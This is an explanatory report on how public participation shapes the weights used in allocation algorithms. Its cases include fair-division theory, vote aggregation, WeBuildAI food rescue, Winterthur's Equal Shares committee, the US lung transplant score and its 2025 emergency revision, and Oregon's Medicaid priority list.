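Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking for both kinds of preference. In a standard allocation problem, people say how much they value each item and the designer maximises the total. Shirali and colleagues let people say how much they dislike inequality as well, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

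vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × Σ max(uⱼ − uᵢ, 0) / (n − 1) − βᵢ × Σ max(uᵢ − uⱼ, 0) / (n − 1)

Here uᵢ is the value person i gets from her own items, and n is the number of people. The first sum adds up how far she is behind each person who is better off, and α is how much she minds being behind. The second adds up how far she is ahead of each person who is worse off, and β is how much she minds being ahead. The model assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α ≥ β. The designer then maximises the total of v instead of u.

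Suppose a council has home care and transport to give to Ana and Ben. Ana values the care at 10 and the transport at 6, while Ben values the care at 4 and the transport at 5. For both, α is 0.2 and β is 0.1.

| Allocation | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Total benefit | Total after counting inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets both | 16 | 0 | 16 | 11.2 |
| Ana gets care, Ben gets transport | 10 | 5 | 15 | 13.5 |

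The standard method gives Ana everything. When the council counts inequality, Ben gets the transport. This lowers total benefit by 1 point but raises the wider measure by 2.3 points. Ana keeps the care because Ben values it too little. With these values of α and β, an item goes to the worse-off person only if they value it at least 54% as much as the better-off person does.

The gain can never be negative, because the new allocation is by definition the best one on the wider measure. The important quantity is the ratio of the gain to the loss, which Shirali and colleagues show has no upper limit. When two people value an item almost equally, giving it to the worse-off one causes almost no loss and may greatly reduce inequality.

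They also prove a limit on the loss, which rises roughly in line with people's aversion to inequality and does not depend on how many people take part. In a large population where everyone has Ana's and Ben's α and β, the most that could be lost is

2(α + β) / (1 + α + β) = 0.6 / 1.3

or about 46% of the total benefit. By contrast, if the designer imposes certain fairness rules outright, such as requiring that nobody envy anyone else's share, the worst-case loss approaches 100% as the population grows.

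Shirali and colleagues describe the loss as small, but a guarantee that it won't exceed 46% would not reassure many budget officers. Losses that large arise only when worse-off people want the same things as better-off people but value them considerably less. If people's tastes vary widely and are unrelated to one another, the expected loss grows with the square of their aversion to inequality, so it is much smaller when that aversion is mild.

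One person can still lose a lot. If everybody wants the same things and one person values them slightly more, the standard method may give her nearly everything. Sharing them among n people could then divide her benefit by almost n while barely changing the total. In the example, Ana's v falls from 14.4 to 9.5, so she too is worse off, even after the council counts her dislike of being ahead.

These results are mathematical and don't measure anyone's aversion to inequality. They assume that people can and will honestly state α and β. They also treat the two numbers as fixed, although attitudes to inequality may depend on how scarce the resource is. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models a society that cares more about equality when it is better off. Its rule gives ventilators to the most vulnerable patients unless supply falls below a certain level, when it gives them to the strongest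 patients so that more people survive. People's answers can also depend on their role. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites experiments in which people who had to bargain over an allocation cared more about inequality and waste than about whether anyone would envy another's share.

### Averages, groups and votes

The simplest way to combine people's weights is to average them. Suppose that half of a city's residents would give urgency 90% of the weight in a housing score and waiting time 10%, while the other half would do the reverse. The average is 50% for each, which describes nobody. Three people apply for one home:

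| Applicant | Urgency | Waiting time | Total with 90% on urgency | Total with 10% on urgency | Total with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

C gets the home, although no resident would have put C first. This may be a fair compromise, since C is everyone's second choice. But if the agency announced that residents consider the two criteria equally important, it would be reporting an opinion none of them holds.

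When the groups differ in size, averaging their weights favours the larger one by more than its share of residents justifies. Suppose 70% of residents give urgency 90% of the weight and waiting time 10%, while the other 30% do the reverse. The average weight on urgency is then 66%. Suppose also that in each pair of applicants, one leads on urgency and the other on waiting time, with each lead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points. The two groups disagree about 89% of these pairs. The average produces the minority's choice in only 23% of those disagreements, less than the minority's 30% share of residents. If each group put all its weight on its favourite criterion, the figure would fall to 21%.

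Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, prove that this happens more generally, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. People also have a reason to exaggerate, because a more extreme answer pulls the average further. The researchers find that a stable outcome, in which neither group could do better by changing its answers, does not always exist, and that when it does, the majority wins every dispute.

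*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), a well-known proposal for automated ethics, drew on the Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. It proposed estimating a set of weights for each person and averaging them.

Feffer and colleagues discuss using the median or a "randomized dictatorship" instead. With a single weight, nobody can move the median by exaggerating in the direction they already lean. But in the example the median is 90%, so the minority would lose every dispute. A randomized dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's weights. The minority would then win about 30% of disputes, but an agency might struggle to explain to a refused applicant that the decision depended on which resident was picked. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for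 Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explores voting rules designed to give groups proportionate influence over a long series of decisions.

An agency can also give each group equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose it asks 90 residents, who put 30% of the weight on urgency, and 10 caseworkers, who put 90% on it. Urgency gets 36% if every person counts equally and 60% if the two groups do. In the earlier example of two applicants for one home, A got the home when urgency had more than 57% of the weight, so A would get it only if the groups counted equally. Equal group weights keep a large group from outweighing a small one, which is useful when turnout is uneven, as it was in the US consultation on lung allocation. But someone has to define the groups, and splitting one group in two would double its weight relative to each of the others.

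Voting rules avoid averaging weights. Under the Borda rule, each voter ranks the options and gives each option one point for every option below it. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, and two voters rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. More voters rank A first, but none rank B last. If C then finds a home elsewhere and leaves the list, A beats B by 3 points to 2, even though no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

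The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. The rule must put A above B whenever everyone does, order A and B using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person dictate the result. The Borda rule breaks the second condition.

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method, but some methods are still better than others. With only two options, a majority vote meets all the theorem's conditions. The theorem also requires a method to work for every possible pattern of opinion, and real opinions may be more orderly. If people disagree only about one weight, as in a score with two criteria, majority votes on each pair of applicants produce a consistent ranking, which matches the ranking of the person with the median weight. Finally,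 the theorem covers only methods that combine rankings. Averaging weights also takes into account how strongly people feel, but this requires assuming that one person's 10 points mean the same as another's.

Even a good rule for combining votes can give poor results if the ballots collect too little information. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues compare ways for residents to vote on public projects, assuming the aim is to maximise total benefit. When voters choose their favourite set of projects within the budget, the worst-case result is about as bad as with no votes at all. For example, if ten projects would each use the whole budget and each gets a tenth of the votes, the ballots cannot show that every voter likes one particular project as much as their own choice. Rankings give more information, but the best format, both in theory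 and in tests on data from two Boston elections, had voters approve every project they valued above a set level.

Newer methods wait longer before combining people's preferences. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, estimate how much each group would value each possible decision, try several compromise rules, and select the one that scores best on measures the user chooses. Their method assumes honest answers and still gives whoever chooses the measures a great deal of power. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) sorts citizens into several groups with shared values, so that a government could offer different energy policies in different areas, but this would not help with a single waiting list. An agency could at least publish the disagreement alongside the result. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes this for cities, with a log of unresolved objections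 that could trigger a review or limits on the system's use.

### WeBuildAI: models that vote on each delivery

Lee and colleagues tested a voting system with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends volunteers to collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. The charity faced a familiar allocation problem, though it was not a government system. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient saved volunteers' time, but donors tended to be in wealthier areas.

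Over a year, the researchers worked with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed on factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. A computer used these answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the computer's model of their views and five preferred their own rule.

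When a donation came in, every participant's model would rank all possible recipients, and the Borda rule would combine the rankings. A staff member would see the top 12 and make the final choice. All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because there were only three staff members, each had about five times as many votes as each person from a recipient organisation.

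The researchers tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. *WeBuildAI* measures how evenly donations were distributed using the Gini index, on which 0 means that every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means that one receives them all. The index was 68 under the staff's actual decisions and 42 under the algorithm. The algorithm also sent donations to poorer areas (with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% under the staff's decisions) and reduced the median distance from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

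This is a clear improvement on what the staff had done, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from participation. Choosing recipients at random gave a lower Gini index of 32, and the researchers did not test a formula written by the charity alone. Any consistent formula that accounted for need and distance might have done well. The results also come from a simulation, so nobody had yet seen how recipients or volunteers would respond.

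Participants said their involvement made the algorithm fairer, and about a third of them came to view the charity more favourably. One volunteer still thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. The people who ate the food did not take part. The researchers explain that they usually do not know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the food pantries spoke for them, so the study provides little evidence of what affected residents would have chosen. The team has since worked with an international food rescue organisation and is looking for ways to use the method on a larger scale, according to UT Austin's *Current Projects*.

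### Komitee Equal Shares: dividing power between individuals and groups

In Winterthur, Switzerland, a private foundation lets a committee of residents chosen by lot distribute about 400,000 Swiss francs a year to local cultural projects. In 2024, the committee allocated half the money by individual votes and the other half through group discussion. Some members were unsure whether to follow their own taste or judge on behalf of the city.

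*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a system for 2025 that gave each role its own share of the budget. The 38 members agreed on eight aims, such as encouraging curiosity and supporting newcomers to the cultural scene, and each member distributed 15 points among them to set their weights. Members also said how to divide the budget between group judgements about these aims and individual votes. The share they proposed for group judgements ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 49.5%, so the committee settled on an even split.

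Half of the 380,000 francs nominally belonged to individuals, at about 5,000 each. The other half belonged to the aims in proportion to their weights, so curiosity and learning, with 19%, had 36,100 francs, while tradition and history, with 6%, had 11,400. On decision day, small groups discussed how well the projects served each aim and gave the projects points. Members then each distributed 20 points among the projects they personally wanted.

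The points determined how much of each supporter's budget was available to a project. A computer identified the projects whose supporters could jointly cover the cost, funded the one with the most support and charged its supporters in proportion. It repeated this until no remaining project was affordable. A travelling puppet theatre, for example, won 14,893 francs with support from 17 individuals and several groups. Neither the individuals nor the groups could have funded it alone. A majority could not decide everything, because its members' money ran out as their projects won. Everyone received a receipt showing where their share had gone.

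The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals. If it had funded the projects with the most points until the money ran out, it would have funded 35 using individual votes alone, or 33 using group points alone. The chosen projects also had a higher total score on the committee's aims, mainly because there were more of them. The comparison does not show whether combining the two kinds of judgement helped, because the simpler methods also used a different spending rule.

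Thirty of the 32 members who answered a survey afterwards were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part, although one felt that individual votes had got somewhat lost. Members were paid 500 francs each, and about 60% had a university-level education. One of the two researchers helped design the process, and the other worked for the foundation.

The two roles were also hard to separate. Members saw the groups' points before casting their own votes and were much more likely to support projects that other groups had backed. But they held back from supporting projects that had done unexpectedly well with the groups, and one member dropped every project that already had very high group support. Some individual votes were therefore based on guesses about which projects still needed help, so an analyst could not treat them simply as each member's preferences.

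## What happened when patients and the public helped set the weights for US lung transplants?

In 2020, the US transplant network asked patients and professionals how to rank people waiting for lungs. It gave their answers to an expert committee that was free to depart from them, whereas residents' points in Winterthur directly decided which projects got money. The weights in the new score, introduced in 2023, lasted just over three years, until the network's board changed them against the committee's advice.

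The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States. Committees of volunteers, including doctors and patients, develop the rules, and a board of directors approves them. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. The waiting list for lungs gained 3,710 people in 2024, and surgeons transplanted 3,340 donor lungs, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 1,000 patients were still waiting.

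### One score instead of categories

Before March 2023, the network divided candidates into categories by age, blood type and distance from the donor hospital, and offered lungs to one category after another. Within each category, the candidate with the highest lung allocation score came first. Shin and colleagues give the formula:

score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1,095

Here W is how many days of the next year the patient could expect to live without a transplant, and P is how many days of the first year after a transplant. A patient who could expect 100 days without a transplant and 300 days with one would score 75.8. A patient with 300 days without and 360 days with would score 44.7. Because the formula doubles W, losing one day of expected life on the waiting list raised a patient's score as much as gaining two days after the operation, so urgency had two-thirds of the weight and survival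 after transplant had one-third.

The distance categories created abrupt cutoffs. From 2017, the first category ended 250 nautical miles from the donor hospital, so a candidate 249 miles away could rank above a much sicker one 251 miles away. In 2018 the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that ran the network, decided to replace the categories with a single composite score, which it called "continuous distribution". Candidates would still earn points for being close to the donor, but a sufficiently ill patient further away could rank above a nearer one.

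The lung committee settled on six criteria. Two of them, medical urgency and survival after transplant, came from the old score. Candidate biology gives points to people whose blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors. Two more criteria give extra points to candidates under 18 and to those who have donated an organ. Placement efficiency gives points for being near the donor hospital, which saves travel and time.

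### What 196 people said

The network put the analytic hierarchy process online in the late summer of 2020 and promoted it at regional and committee meetings. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people responded. They compared the six criteria in 15 pairs and answered one more question about two kinds of efficiency. The average participant took eight minutes, or about half a minute per comparison.

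Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of participants and patients 31%. The "patients" group included relatives and donors. According to OPTN (2020) minutes from 15 October, two-thirds of this group were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17%, or about ten people, were transplant candidates or their relatives. About 5% of all participants, also around ten people, were members of the general public or "other". Many of the patients lived around Washington, DC, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

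To stop hospital professionals from dominating the result, UNOS staff also calculated an average that gave six groups of participants equal weight. Specialists from tissue-matching laboratories were 4% of participants, so each counted about 11 times as much as each hospital professional. The table shows this average beside the committee's answers and the weights the network later adopted.

| Criterion | Community, 2020 | Lung committee, 2020 | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
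|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 18% | 27% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Candidate biology | 18% | 19% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Prior living donor | 11% | 9% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |

(Alcorn's report prints 10% for the committee's weight on biology, but the column then adds up to only 91%, and 19% fits the report's other figures.)

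The community and the committee both gave high priority to children and low priority to efficiency. They differed most on urgency and survival. Of the weight shared by these two goals, the general public gave 36% to urgency and 64% to survival, almost the reverse of the 67/33 split in the score then in use. Every group of participants gave survival more weight than that score did, and hospital professionals came closest to it with 56/44. The committee gave survival less weight than the score did, with a split of about 75/25.

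The public's figure comes from about ten people who chose to take part, so it doesn't show that Americans wanted to reverse the old formula. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and said the committee should read participants' comments alongside the ratings. UNOS staff told the committee that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. That approach is reasonable for collecting arguments, but it makes the percentages look more precise than they are.

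### What the committee did with the answers

Before the committee repeated the exercise itself, UNOS staff translated the weights into exchange rates. Under the committee's first set of weights, one day less to live on the waiting list counted as much as being 47 nautical miles closer to the donor, according to OPTN (2020) minutes from 21 October. It counted as much as 27 miles under the community's weights and about one mile under the old policy.

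One member found these figures unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. UNOS had considered a discrete choice experiment but thought these worked less well with patients. Some patients found even the simpler exercise stressful because they felt they were "playing God".

Some of the apparent disagreement between the committee and the community may have arisen because they interpreted "survival" differently. The exercise defined it as survival for one year after the transplant, but many participants wrote comments about longer periods. Committee members had answered with one year in mind and said they would have answered differently about long-term survival. As the chair pointed out, almost every recipient lives for a year, so one-year survival does little to distinguish candidates.

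The committee discussed the pairs one by one and took informal polls. Thirteen of 15 members put priority for under-18s above medical urgency. Some relied on the "fair innings" argument, which holds that children should have the chance to live as many years as older people already have. Others were uneasy about ranking a 17-year-old above a 19-year-old who was close to death, and registry staff noted that only about half of recipients under 18 survive for five years. Federal law supported some priority for children, because the National Organ Transplant Act mentions their unique needs.

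Former living donors had less support. Ten of 15 members wanted to remove their priority. One argued that donating a kidney does not cause a later need for a lung, and that other good deeds earn no points. The committee's vice chair reported that many donors were uncomfortable about going ahead of sicker patients. The community's average weight for this criterion was 11%, but staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover donated organs and offer them to hospitals, ranked it first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. UNOS staff warned that the committee's choice would set a precedent for other organs, and the 2023 score kept the priority at 5%.

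The law limited these choices but did not set the weights. The committee had to match its criteria to the goals in the Act and in a federal regulation known as the Final Rule. Under its guiding documents, the network should balance fairness against the total benefit from transplants, but it does not have to weigh them equally.

### How simulation led to the 2023 weights

Transplant committees had usually chosen weights, simulated the results and revised the weights if they disliked the results. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe a tool that instead let users enter the outcomes they wanted, then searched for the weights that came closest to producing them. In one illustration, the user asked for the fewest deaths while limiting the median travel distance to 200 nautical miles and not lowering the transplant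 rate for young children. The tool's weights reduced simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

The team used the tool to plot deaths on the waiting list against travel distance. Raising the efficiency weight above about 10% shortened journeys but caused considerably more deaths, while lowering it below 10% lengthened journeys and saved few lives. The committee chose 10%. Flying lungs further would have brought little benefit, so the committee avoided the harder decision of how many extra miles to accept to save a life.

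For biology, the team compared 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights. With a higher biology weight, candidates with type O blood received more transplants and everyone else received fewer. A very high weight would have widened the differences between blood groups. Partly for this reason, the committee gave blood type only 5% of the total weight, as part of the 15% for biology. The simulations used patients and donors from 2009 to 2011, more than a decade before the score took effect.

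The network's board approved the committee's proposal, and the score took effect on 9 March 2023. Its weights were 25% for urgency, 25% for survival, 15% for biology, 25% for patient access (20% for children and 5% for former donors) and 10% for efficiency.

The participants in the 2020 exercise gave the committee a reason to reconsider its views but could not make it do so, and it is hard to tell how much they influenced these numbers. The clearest sign of influence is that urgency and survival now had equal weight, much as the community had wanted, although the committee had initially favoured urgency by almost three to one. But the new score also predicted survival over five years instead of one, and committee members had already said that a longer period would change their answers. The efficiency weight matches the community's 10%, but Papalexopoulos and colleagues attribute that choice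 to the simulation.

### Results after 2023

Fewer people have died or become too ill for a transplant while waiting since the change. Kadir, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent*, compared adults who joined the list before and after it. Among those who needed only lungs, the share who died or became too ill fell from 8.6% of people who joined between January 2018 and early March 2023 to 3.9% of those who joined over the next three years. About 8% of the later group were still waiting when the data ended, but excluding them raises the second figure only to 4.2%.

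That is a large fall, though the score may not account for all of it. Deaths on the waiting list had already been declining for a decade, the earlier period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the mix of diseases changed. The evidence about access is more specific. Candidates who needed a liver as well as lungs had been much less likely than other candidates to get a transplant within 180 days, but the gap narrowed from 27.8 percentage points to 11.5.

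*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of early studies, also finds that transplant rates rose and short-term survival after surgery did not fall. Access seems to have improved for women, short people and some patients with antibodies that make matching difficult.

Candidates with type O blood did less well. They make up nearly half of the waiting list and can accept only type O lungs, which candidates of other blood types can also use. The old categories favoured candidates whose blood type was identical to the donor's over those whose type was only compatible, but the composite score dropped this rule. Shin and colleagues report that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation found in its analyses that the initial weighting disadvantaged type O candidates, and that the network then adjusted the weighting.

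Neeraj Sinha, who works for one of the network's member institutions, writes in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that transplant rates for type O candidates fell significantly soon after March 2023. Sinha adds that the simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping the old rule, and that rates improved after a correction in September 2023. The correction gave these candidates 5 points, the most possible under the 5% weight for blood type. So the network appears to have kept the weight and changed the scale that converts blood types into points. Participants in 2020 had compared "candidate biology" with other criteria, but nobody had asked them about that scale.

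Even after the correction, the committee was again looking for ways to raise transplant rates for type O candidates, according to OPTN (2025) minutes from 14 October.

### Lungs offered out of sequence

By then HRSA had a different concern, which was that staff at organ procurement organisations sometimes skip people on the list when offering lungs. They are supposed to make offers in the order of candidates' scores. An HRSA representative said about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. The agency's preliminary analysis linked the rise in this practice to the 2023 score, and on 16 October 2025 the board asked the lung committee to look for changes that would make the list easier to follow.

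The agency had a plausible explanation. After the new score came in, the median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 places on a list rose from about 8 to 15, according to OPTN (2025) minutes from 30 October, so staff had more hospitals to deal with. In HRSA's data, skipping was more common when there were more hospitals near the top. Hospitals get an hour to answer the first offer and 30 minutes for each later one. A committee member from a procurement organisation said that reaching the 20th place could take more than 11 hours. Giving nearby candidates more points would bring fewer, closer hospitals to the top.

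Committee members doubted that this was the main cause. Most skipping happened early in the list, before staff had contacted many hospitals. An HRSA representative thought it might have become a habit, while the procurement member blamed late refusals and time limits set by donors' families or hospitals. The 30 minutes also apply to each candidate, even when several are at the same hospital, so moving nearer hospitals up the list would not necessarily speed up the process. The committee noted that a few organisations were responsible for most cases. It wanted the network to investigate them and introduce efficiency measures the board had already approved, such as better filters for offers that a hospital would never accept. It opposed any change to the score likely to increase deaths on the waiting list.

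The board still wanted a proposal by 20 November. On 17 November, the committee reviewed simulations of three options. The one it disliked least, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), would raise the efficiency weight from 10% to 15% and cut points more steeply for distances between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. In the simulation, this shortened the median journey by about 100 miles but only reduced the number of programmes in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Transplant rates for type O candidates hardly changed, and rates for children and the shortest candidates fell slightly. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though the increase was within the margin of error.

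Staff from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, advised caution. Deaths on the waiting list are rare enough that a real increase could take a long time to detect, and patients who wait longer may survive until their transplant but be much sicker by then. Disadvantages can also add up, as they can for a short woman with type O blood. Registry staff also suggested that the change could increase skipping if hospitals tried to make up for their hard-to-match patients' reduced access.

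All 12 members who voted recommended leaving the weights unchanged while the network monitored the problem. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine picked the 15% option and three abstained.

### The emergency vote

Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to change the weights, using an emergency procedure that let it consult the public afterwards. According to an OPTN (2025) summary of the meeting, the board had heard that skipping was already falling sharply and approaching its level before the 2023 score. Members discussed whether the improvement would last once people stopped paying attention.

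HRSA's representatives had argued that patients were entitled to an orderly system, that skipping had affected about 90% of people on the waiting list, and that skipping exposed the network to lawsuits whose costs took money away from patients. They also questioned the predicted deaths, because the simulation assumed that staff would follow the list, which staff often did not do. In October, an HRSA representative had told the committee that the agency would not tell it which policy to make. But the minutes of a February executive committee meeting (OPTN, 2026) describe the board's vote as a response to an HRSA directive.

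The new weights took effect in May 2026. To make room for the extra 5 points, the network multiplied every other weight by 85/90, so urgency fell from 25% to 23.6% and children's priority from 20% to 18.9%. When a distant, sicker patient competes with a nearer one, the lower weight on urgency and the higher weight on distance both favor the nearer patient. The largest possible advantage in distance can now offset a gap of 64% of the urgency scale, up from 40% under the 2023 weights.

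Suppose candidate A is next to the donor hospital, and so gets all the efficiency points, but gets only half the urgency points. Candidate B gets 40% of the efficiency points and three-quarters of the urgency points, and the two are otherwise identical. On these two criteria, B would have led by 22.75 to 22.5 under the 2023 weights. Under the 2026 weights, A leads by 26.8 to 23.7 if both keep the same shares of the points. The network also replaced its two distance scales with a new one, so real candidates' shares of the efficiency points changed too.

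### Objections and public comment

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient charity, wrote to HRSA and the network in February with the support of 17 other organisations. It complained that the board had overridden the committee's unanimous advice and that nobody had said when patients could comment. The minutes support the claim about unanimity, but the letter does not mention that nine members chose the 15% option as a fallback. The letter also goes too far in saying that the modelling shows the change "will negatively impact waitlist mortality", because the simulated increase at 15% was too small to distinguish from chance. The board did not know that the change was safe either, and the deadline it set the committee left little time for modelling.

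The Lung Transplant Foundation later reported that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation had objected that the network had not shown the remedy would work. HRSA says the change will not completely solve the problem. Two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argued in a public comment that hospitals unwilling to travel could already filter out distant offers, so the new weights would mainly hurt patients whose hospitals were willing to do so. Sinha pointed out that the network took six months to implement a supposed emergency measure.

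Sinha also proposed that, if efficiency had to keep its 15%, all 5 points should come from children's priority, because children would still rank well ahead with 15 points. The network had instead reduced everything in proportion, which is also a value judgement, even if it may sound neutral. Sinha's alternative would take points from the criterion that the community had weighted most heavily in 2020.

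Both the community and the committee had given efficiency the lowest weight in that exercise, at 10% and 9% respectively. Nobody repeated the exercise before the weight was raised to 15%. In the agency's defence, the 2020 questions assumed that staff would follow the list, so participants never said how much they would give up to ensure that staff did. A carefully weighted score is of little use to patients whom staff skip. But this defence holds only if the new weights reduce skipping, and the evidence for that was weak when the board voted.

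The public could comment until 3 July 2026, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026). Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation said that nearly 350 people had sent comments through its website. Most of them were presumably opposed, since the site offered a template for objecting.

It is unclear what the board has decided since then. An OPTN (2026) agenda for its 20 August meeting lists no vote on the lung score. Under the board's resolution, the emergency change expires 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

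## What do people choose, and how much depends on how they are asked?

Extra information can change people's answers, as a member of the lung committee acknowledged. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues tested whether people allocating housing favour the homeless household in most danger, and whether predictions about each household's future change their choice.

### The most vulnerable household or the best outcome

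The participants were online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose which of two households should get a place in transitional housing, which provides stable accommodation and other support for an extended period. The other household would go to an emergency shelter. The researchers had used records from St Louis, Missouri, to build a model that predicted how likely a household was to need homeless services again within two years with each kind of help. They showed participants each prediction as low, medium or high.

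In the final task, people saw only the predictions for each household. Of 179 participants who were not told whom to favour, 94 consistently chose the household with the better prospects in transitional housing, 67 consistently chose the household more likely to become homeless again after a shelter stay, and 18 followed neither pattern.

Participants' choice of principle depended partly on whether they had seen predictions in an earlier task. Among those who followed one of the two principles, 65% of people who had seen predictions favoured the better outcome (82 of 126), compared with 34% of those who had not (12 of 35). Kube and colleagues infer that people fall into three groups of roughly equal size: those who always favour vulnerability, those who always favour outcomes, and those who switch from vulnerability to outcomes after seeing predictions. However, they did not observe anyone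 switching, and the group without earlier exposure was small. The margin of error around the 31-point gap runs from about 13 to 49 points, so the share of people who switch could be much smaller or larger than a third.

Showing participants predictions also revealed disagreement that a survey using only written descriptions would have largely missed. In an earlier task, participants judged ten pairs in which one household was more vulnerable and the other had the better predicted outcome. When they saw only descriptions, such as income and disability, both types of participant chose the better-outcome household in about four of the ten pairs. When they also saw predictions, the outcome-minded chose it in 6.8 pairs on average and the vulnerability-minded in 2.7.

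In this experiment, the household with the "better outcome" was the one least likely to return after transitional housing, which is not always the one that transitional housing would help most. The experiment used three levels of risk, which were too coarse to test whether people prioritize the household that would be helped most. The participants were overwhelmingly white and male, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with caseworkers.

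The two principles favoured different households in 34% of random pairs from the St Louis records when the researchers used exact probabilities. With five households competing for one place, the figure was 63%. An agency that added predicted outcomes to its caseworkers' screens might therefore change who gets housed without changing its written policy.

### Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

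In the late 1980s, Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four representatives of consumers and purchasers would rank treatments by importance. The legislature would then decide how far down the list the state could afford to go.

DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, describe how the commission consulted the public. It held 12 hearings and about 50 focus groups, and paid for a telephone survey of 1,001 residents. The survey asked people to rate health problems from 0, meaning as bad as death, to 100, meaning good health. The commission combined the average ratings with clinicians' estimates of what each treatment achieved. In simplified form, it then calculated

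cost per year of good health = cost of treatment / (gain in well-being × years the gain lasts)

where well-being runs from 0 to 1. Treatments with a lower result ranked higher.

Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and improves a patient's well-being by 0.1 for four years. That equals 0.4 years of good health, at $100 per year. Suppose an appendix operation costs $4,500 and saves a patient who will live another 50 years with a well-being of 0.9. That equals 45 years of good health, also at $100 per year. The formula ranks the two treatments equally. It would rank the cap higher if the cap cost $30. The price of one operation would pay for 112 caps, and the formula treats their many small benefits as equivalent to the operation's one large benefit.

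Oregon's first list, published in May 1990, covered about 2,000 procedures (Perry and Hotze, 2011, *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*). It placed surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, at about the same level as dental caps (Baron and Ubel, 2001, *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*). DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, say that correcting teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions, and that the list conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. *Priority setting in health care*, a review of eight countries, instead attributes the commission's change of method to a public outcry.

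Bad data were part of the problem. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the list, which was supposed to follow cost-effectiveness, with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found almost no correlation (−0.08). The 1991 list, which the commission made after dropping the formula, matched the published estimates better (+0.39).

The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992) that 38% of respondents to the telephone survey had given some logically inconsistent answers. For example, 13% rated a health problem above the state they had called the best possible.

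The order of the questions probably distorted some weights too. Respondents first rated a combination of problems that included living in a hospital or nursing home, being confined to a bed or wheelchair, and losing consciousness. They then rated it again as the interviewer removed one problem at a time. Analysts used the change in rating as the weight of each removed problem, but they compared the last remaining problem, confinement to a bed or wheelchair, with the best possible health. Confinement came out as a loss of 0.560 on the scale from 0 to 1, while living in a hospital or nursing home came out as a loss of only 0.049, less than the 0.055 for wearing glasses.

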